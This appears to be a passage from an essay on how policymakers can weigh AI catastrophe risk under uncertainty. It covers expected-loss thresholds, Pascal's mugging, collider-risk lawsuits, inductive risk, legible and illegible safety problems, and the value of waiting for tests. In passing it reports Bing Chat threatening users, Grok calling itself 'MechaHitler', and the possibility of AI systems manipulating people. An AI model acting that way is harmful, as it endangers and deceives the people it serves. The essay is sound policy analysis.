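If the loss is 1,000, they disagree about the measure, and it matters whether she can persuade him. She only has to bring him above 1 per cent, where the measure becomes worth its cost, rather than all the way to 20 per cent. If the loss is 100,000, he should accept the measure even though he still thinks she is wrong about AI. With these figures, they disagree about the measure only when the loss is between 50 and about 8,300.

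If one unit is a billion dollars, a loss of 100,000 is slightly less than the world's annual output. An existential catastrophe would cost far more than that, so the two of them should agree on any measure this cheap and effective. They would still disagree about expensive ones. At a loss of 100,000, for example, she would think a measure that costs 100 and removes a tenth of the risk was well worth the money, and he would not.

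They may also both be wrong about the share of the risk removed, which is often the least certain of the four numbers. A ban on some kind of AI research might remove a tenth of the risk, or might add a twentieth by moving the research to a less careful country. If the chance of the first outcome is 60 per cent and of the second 40 per cent, the ban removes 4 per cent of the risk on average. Someone who thinks the danger is high has the most reason to check this number, because by her own estimate a measure that backfires does more harm.

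### Enormous losses and tiny probabilities

The rule gives absurd results if people can make the claimed loss as large as they like. Suppose an unarmed man stops you in the street and says that unless you hand over your wallet, he will use magic to kill ten trillion people in another universe. You think there is a one in a billion chance that he is telling the truth. Keeping the wallet would then lead to 10,000 deaths on average, so under the rule you should hand it over. If you hesitate, he can claim an even larger number. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God.

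You should keep the wallet. The man can add zeros without any effort, so the bigger his number, the less reason you have to believe it. As far as you can tell, paying him is also as likely to increase the risk to those people as to reduce it, since another stranger could threaten to kill them if you pay.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that similar reasoning strongly influences people who work on AI safety. Some of them count everyone who might ever be born among the losses, so almost any probability of catastrophe above zero makes AI risk the world's top priority.

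Johnson shows how unstable such calculations are, using the fear of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. Two physicists had concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". If the loss of the planet is counted as infinite, Johnson puts the expected loss at zero when that phrase means a probability of zero, but at infinity when it means one in a trillion.

Finite figures vary almost as widely. At $5 million per life, a common figure in economics, he values the world's population in 2009 at $30 quadrillion. Counting everyone who might live in the next five billion years brings the total to nearly $4 septillion, or 4 followed by 24 zeros. Yet American courts generally award nothing for death itself, only for effects such as a family's loss, so if everyone died suddenly, the damages might be zero.

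Johnson also reworks Judge Richard Posner's cost-benefit analysis of an earlier collider. Posner allowed for a one in a million chance that the collider would destroy the world, and found that it would leave the world $100 million worse off. Johnson changed two of the guesses modestly and got a gain of $1.1 billion. He seems to have left out Posner's doubling of the loss to allow for future lives, but even with the doubling the gain is about $950 million. Johnson concludes that cost-benefit analysis is little help in such cases. That is true when costs and benefits are as close as in Posner's calculation, but when one is a hundred times the other, a guess has to be much further off to reverse the decision.

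A defender of the case for AI danger can therefore avoid a Pascal's mugging by counting only people alive today, of whom there are about eight billion. If the sceptic's estimate of 0.12 per cent is right and a catastrophe would kill nearly all of them, a measure that removes a tenth of the risk saves 960,000 lives on average. At $5 million per life, that is worth $4.8 trillion. The sceptic's estimate is also about one in 830, which is far higher than one in a billion. Skydivers carry a reserve parachute for a similar risk, since the main one fails about once in a thousand jumps.

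The danger of a Pascal's mugging returns with small projects. A campaigner might say that her newsletter removes a millionth of the risk, which by the sceptic's figures would save nine or ten lives in expectation. But neither she nor the sceptic can tell whether the newsletter reduces the risk by a millionth, has no effect, or increases it by a millionth. She needs some evidence that the newsletter does any good before the size of the catastrophe becomes relevant.

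### What false alarms cost

Anyone who follows the rule will take many precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. If a 1 per cent chance of danger is enough to justify a measure, the measure will prove unnecessary about 99 times in 100. A needless precaution is therefore weak evidence of a bad decision. Hansen and Tickner found four false alarms among 88 alleged ones, but a count like this doesn't settle how cautious to be, because that also depends on the losses each false alarm caused and the losses each missed danger would have caused.

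Deciding whether to take a precaution requires counting all the harm it could do. The 1976 flu vaccinations caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. That risk would have been worth taking in an epidemic, but the epidemic never came. Delaying an AI system would also do harm if the system would have helped doctors treat patients sooner.

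False alarms also use up trust. A campaigner who warns that each new AI model could be the last will be wrong nearly every time, even if she is right to worry, and by the tenth warning few people will be listening. She should count that lost attention as a harm of the first nine warnings. A government also can't afford every measure that satisfies the rule. It should start with those that reduce expected loss the most per pound, and these may have nothing to do with AI.

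### Probabilities that may only be guesses

Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to the first number in the rule. They think nobody can justify a probability of extinction by AI well enough for a government to act on it, and they consider three ways a forecaster might try. She could count similar cases, as car insurers do, but nothing similar has happened. She could reason from a theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. They infer how rare large impacts are from thousands of small ones and use physics to predict what a large one would do, but nobody has a comparable theory of how people will develop and govern AI. Or she could offer her own judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

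In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction before 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too close to zero to show on a graph.

A good track record would not tell a government whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Somebody would have to compare about a hundred million forecasts by one standard scoring method, or a trillion by another, to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster would score better. A person who says 1 per cent when the truth is one in a million can therefore have an excellent record. Very low estimates are also hard to check. If a sceptic says 0.12 per cent and the truth is 1 per cent, somebody would need a few hundred comparable events to show the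 error, and there are none.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, the people who would have used those models lose that freedom because of a danger that nobody has been able to demonstrate to them. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

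In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. That is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, and it is no better supported than the forecasts they reject. Englander was happy to look for policies that help if the risk is negligible, as long as someone also checks that they help if the risk is high.

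A government that declines to name a probability still acts on one. In the example with a loss of 100,000, the measure is worth its cost at any probability above 0.01 per cent, so a minister who rejects it because the forecasts are unreliable is acting as if the probability were lower than that. He could answer that he can't justify the measure to the people who would bear its cost. That is a good reason to reject a ban but a poor reason to reject a research grant.

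He can instead try the whole range of estimates and see whether the decision changes. If it does, he has to decide how much weight each estimate deserves. Suppose the sceptic from the first example gives a 5 per cent chance that the concerned experts have understood something he hasn't, and that 20 per cent is the right figure. Allowing for a mistake in his own reasoning, as Ord and colleagues recommend, he gets

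0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 0.12 = 1.1 per cent,

which is just enough for him to accept the measure he had refused. But anyone could push up his average by inventing a frightening estimate, so he should give weight only to people whose reasoning he has some cause to respect.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. They also favoured resilience, meaning a society's ability to limit damage and recover from it, over attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Better defences against cyberattacks and epidemics would be worth having even if AI posed no danger of its own. Sceptics and concerned experts disagree about how much such defences would help against AI far more capable than people.

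### How much evidence is enough

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) pointed out that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so somebody has to decide when it is strong enough. Rudner thought this decision must depend on how bad a mistake would be. A factory that tests a drug for a lethal ingredient should demand much stronger evidence than one that tests a batch of belt buckles for defects. He also wondered what probability the builders of the first atomic bomb had demanded before accepting that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had thought about it in those terms.

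Rearranging the rule gives the probability at which a measure becomes worth taking:

cost ÷ (loss × share of the risk removed).

This gives the thresholds of 1 and 0.01 per cent in the first example. Whether there is "enough evidence" that AI is dangerous therefore depends on what action the evidence is meant to justify. A 1 per cent chance may justify paying for a safety test but not closing a company.

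One objection is that scientists should report the probability and leave the decision to others. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that it is 5 per cent, and so has already decided that the evidence for that figure is good enough. He was right that she must decide when to stop checking. But she can separate most of her own fears from the estimate by giving a range and explaining how she reached it, and a minister using the estimate needs her to do so. If she raises her figure because extinction would be terrible, without saying so, and he then multiplies it by the size of the loss, they count the loss twice. Philosophers now call Rudner's problem inductive risk. The paper *Inductive Risk* quotes Heather Douglas's view that scientists should weigh the consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly".

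Each side in the AI debate wants the other to bear the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, as a criminal court does. Someone who compares AI to Rudner's drug puts it on the company that wants to sell the AI. Both comparisons have some force, because governments can do harm by restricting a safe technology or by permitting a dangerous one. It makes sense for the burden to depend on the measure, so that banning a kind of AI requires much better evidence than making its developer publish its safety tests.

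### A judge who can't follow the physics

Johnson worked out what a court should do if asked to stop the Large Hadron Collider. The plaintiffs would first request a preliminary injunction, which halts an activity until a full trial. Under one version of the test, they must show that the harm they would suffer without the injunction sharply outweighs the harm it would cause, and that they have raised "serious questions". The first part is easy, because the destruction of the Earth would be a greater harm than an idle collider. The case therefore depends on whether the danger deserves to be taken seriously, which the judge must decide without being able to follow the physics.

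Johnson finds that the usual tests for expert evidence fail here. Courts ask whether a theory is testable, but the only way to confirm the critics' theory would be to destroy the world. Courts also ask whether most experts accept the theory. Most of the experts here have careers that depend on the collider, and if they had accepted the critics' theory, they would have stopped building it and there would have been no lawsuit.

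Johnson thinks that judges would be wrong to turn such cases away, because scientists could then impose any risk they had agreed among themselves to accept. Judges would also be wrong to grant every request, since anyone with a sufficiently complicated objection could then stop any experiment. He suggests that a judge look at how likely the experts are to be mistaken, in four ways:

- The theory they rely on may be wrong, especially if it is new or still changing.
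- They may have made errors in calculation, observation or modelling.
- Their group may discourage doubt without meaning to.
- They may have something to gain from a reassuring answer.

On the first point, Johnson found that the reasons for thinking the collider safe kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that accelerators would be too weak to make black holes, but by 2001 theorists had shown that this one might be powerful enough. In 2003 the reassurance was that any black holes would evaporate, but in 2004 a respected physicist cast doubt on that. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, then turned to the fallback arguments in the 2008 safety analysis.

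Four physicists wrote a safety study for the earlier American collider, where three of them planned to do experiments. One of their estimates put the risk below one in 5,000, which they called a comfortable margin. After a critic objected, they lowered the estimate to one in 50,000 and stopped offering an opinion on how much risk was acceptable. They were well qualified to estimate the risk, but had no special authority to decide how much of it everybody else should bear.

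Johnson didn't say whether a court should stop the collider, and thought the odds of disaster very slim. The weakness of his approach is that almost any new science would look bad by these standards, since its theories are young and the people who understand it usually work on it. AI certainly would, because the companies that sell it assess its safety themselves and theories about the goals of future systems are still changing. But the warnings about AI depend on the same unsettled theories, and some of the people who give them have careers that depend on the answer too. A judge can't work out from such doubts how probable a disaster is, so they are a better reason to order an independent check than to impose a ban. Johnson mentions a physicist's proposal for such a check, in which one team assesses the danger as objectively as it can and another tries to prove that the experiment is dangerous.

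### Dangers that decision-makers can't see

A company or government may never understand why some people are worried about an AI system. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily recognise and understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to grasp or in a common blind spot. He expects leaders to hold back an AI system while they can see that it has an unsolved problem, but thinks they will probably release it if they can't.

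Dai concludes that solving legible problems may do harm, because it leads leaders to release a system sooner, while it still has illegible ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has an obvious fault and an obscure one, and that each year researchers have a 10 per cent chance of getting the leaders to notice the obscure one. If engineers take six years to fix the obvious fault, the leaders have a 47 per cent chance of noticing the obscure one before release. If the fix takes two years, the chance is only 19 per cent. He therefore thinks that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

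One objection from readers of the post was that legibility comes in degrees, so working on a half-understood problem may be the best way to get it noticed. Dai had acknowledged at the start that he was simplifying a spectrum. Another reader thought that researchers make the most progress on a problem once they can demonstrate it, so abandoning it then would be a mistake.

The most serious objection was that leaders may go ahead despite dangers they can see. One reader noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to make companies release a system even if somebody had clearly shown them a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the leaders in the example would release the system after two years with or without the repair, the repair causes no delay and only helps.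 Dai replied to one such objection by narrowing his argument to problems likely to delay a release. That version is sound, but it covers fewer problems and requires researchers to guess which ones they are.

Many readers also asked for examples. Dai had left them out because most people would fail to understand a truly illegible problem, or would deny that it was one. He later listed some in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. They include the possibilities that AI will give some people enough power to corrupt their values, and that AI systems will manipulate people without anyone intending it. Both are fairly easy to state, so the difficulty may be showing that they are likely or urgent.

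If Dai is right about how leaders decide, demanding short arguments makes them more likely to overlook real dangers. A minister who acts only on dangers that someone can explain in two minutes will miss those that take two hours. He will also avoid many false alarms, and one of Dai's readers suspected that people have neglected many of the obscure problems for good reason.

Dai suggests that decision-makers should assume there are important problems they and their advisers cannot see. This is sensible general advice, but nobody should use it to win a particular argument, because "there may be a danger you don't understand" can be said against any plan, including a plan to delay. A company could make the advice more useful by counting the serious faults it discovered only after releasing earlier systems. If its checks had missed a serious fault in three of ten releases, it would have a reason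 to extend the checks on the eleventh, even though nobody could say what the extra checks would find.

### Evidence that somebody has to collect

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" facing policymakers who would rather wait for clearer evidence. AI systems are improving quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may commit themselves to measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

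Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the evidence won't emerge on its own, because the people best placed to collect it may have reasons not to. In 2023 Microsoft released the chatbot Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the faults but never published a report on what had caused them. Evidence from experience can also look reassuring until a disaster happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes made it easier for engineers to neglect warnings.

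Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the arguments of industries that wanted to avoid regulation. They print three statements with the subjects blacked out and invite readers to guess which is about AI. One comes from a doctor's testimony on tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a letter that members of Congress wrote in 2024 about a Californian AI bill. The statements sound alike, but people also ask for more evidence when a danger is imaginary. The resemblance is therefore a better reason to ask who is funding the calls for delay than to believe that the danger is real.

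Casper and colleagues mainly criticise an article in which 17 researchers called for AI policy based on science. They complain that five of the 17 had industry ties that the article did not disclose. But the two groups' positions are fairly close. The 17 wanted a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policies, and they also called for testing and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues want rules that produce evidence, and object to people who put off even those rules because nobody has proved the danger. They are right that this is circular. If a company need not disclose its accidents until outsiders have shown that accidents are common, outsiders may never be able to show it.

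### When waiting is worth its price

Evidence is worth gathering only if it could change what somebody does. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a measure costs 100 and removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 100,000. The measure is worth taking if the probability of catastrophe is above 1 per cent. Suppose also that researchers could first run a test that gives a warning 80 per cent of the time if a catastrophe is coming, and 10 per cent of the time if it isn't.

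| | Credence now | After a warning | After no warning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.12% | 0.95% | 0.03% | Refuses either way |
| Onlooker | 2% | 14% | 0.45% | Depends on the test |
| Concerned expert | 20% | 67% | 5.3% | Accepts either way |

The sceptic and the concerned expert should not pay anything for this test, however interesting they would find the result. Only the onlooker should. If she takes the measure at once, she expects to gain 0.02 × 10,000 − 100 = 100. If she waits, she will take it only after a warning, which she thinks has an 11.4 per cent chance of coming. She then expects to gain

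0.02 × 0.8 × 10,000 − 0.114 × 100 = 149,

so the test is worth up to 49 to her, as long as the delay does no harm.

Delay often does some harm, since the catastrophe might come first, or the measure might work less well once thousands of companies have built AI into their products. With these numbers, the onlooker should wait for a free test if the measure would keep at least 70 per cent of its value. If it would lose more than 30 per cent, she should act now on the weaker evidence she has.

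Someone waiting for the result of a test can take a reversible measure for some protection in the meantime, and drop it if the result is reassuring. A company that postpones a model's release for three months can still release it later, but it can't get back copies that people have already downloaded, so it has reason to be more careful about allowing downloads than about delaying. A short delay may achieve little, though, and Dai suggests that a long pause could do much more good than several short ones. Temporary rules can also become permanent if somebody comes to profit from them, so it helps to give them an end date.

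The sceptic and the concerned expert could still reach an agreement if the test were better, for example if it gave a false warning only 1 per cent of the time. A warning would then raise the sceptic's credence from 0.12 to 8.8 per cent, and he would want the measure too. He could therefore promise today to support it if a warning comes. He puts the chance of a warning at about one in 90, so he expects to give up little by promising. The concerned expert puts it at about one in six. She would prefer to act now, but if he can block her, his promise helps her far more than another year of argument would. The agreement appeals to both of them partly because they disagree about the probability of catastrophe.

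Such a commitment should specify the test, who will run it and what will happen if it gives a warning. Otherwise, after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, the two sides will disagree about whether it was the warning. Someone other than the company under test should judge the result, for the reasons Johnson gave about the colliders. Both sides should also agree on what follows if no warning comes, since a clean result from a good test is a reason to relax. The sceptic might still break his promise when keeping it becomes expensive, so there is reason to put it in a contract or a law. Nor does such an agreement protect against a danger that gives no sign until it is too late, or one that nobody thought to test for.

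Waiting for better evidence is worth the risk when someone is collecting it, the result could change the decision, and there will still be time to act on it. A minister who says he is waiting for better evidence about AI should be able to say who is looking for it, when they expect to report, and what he will do if the evidence points to danger.
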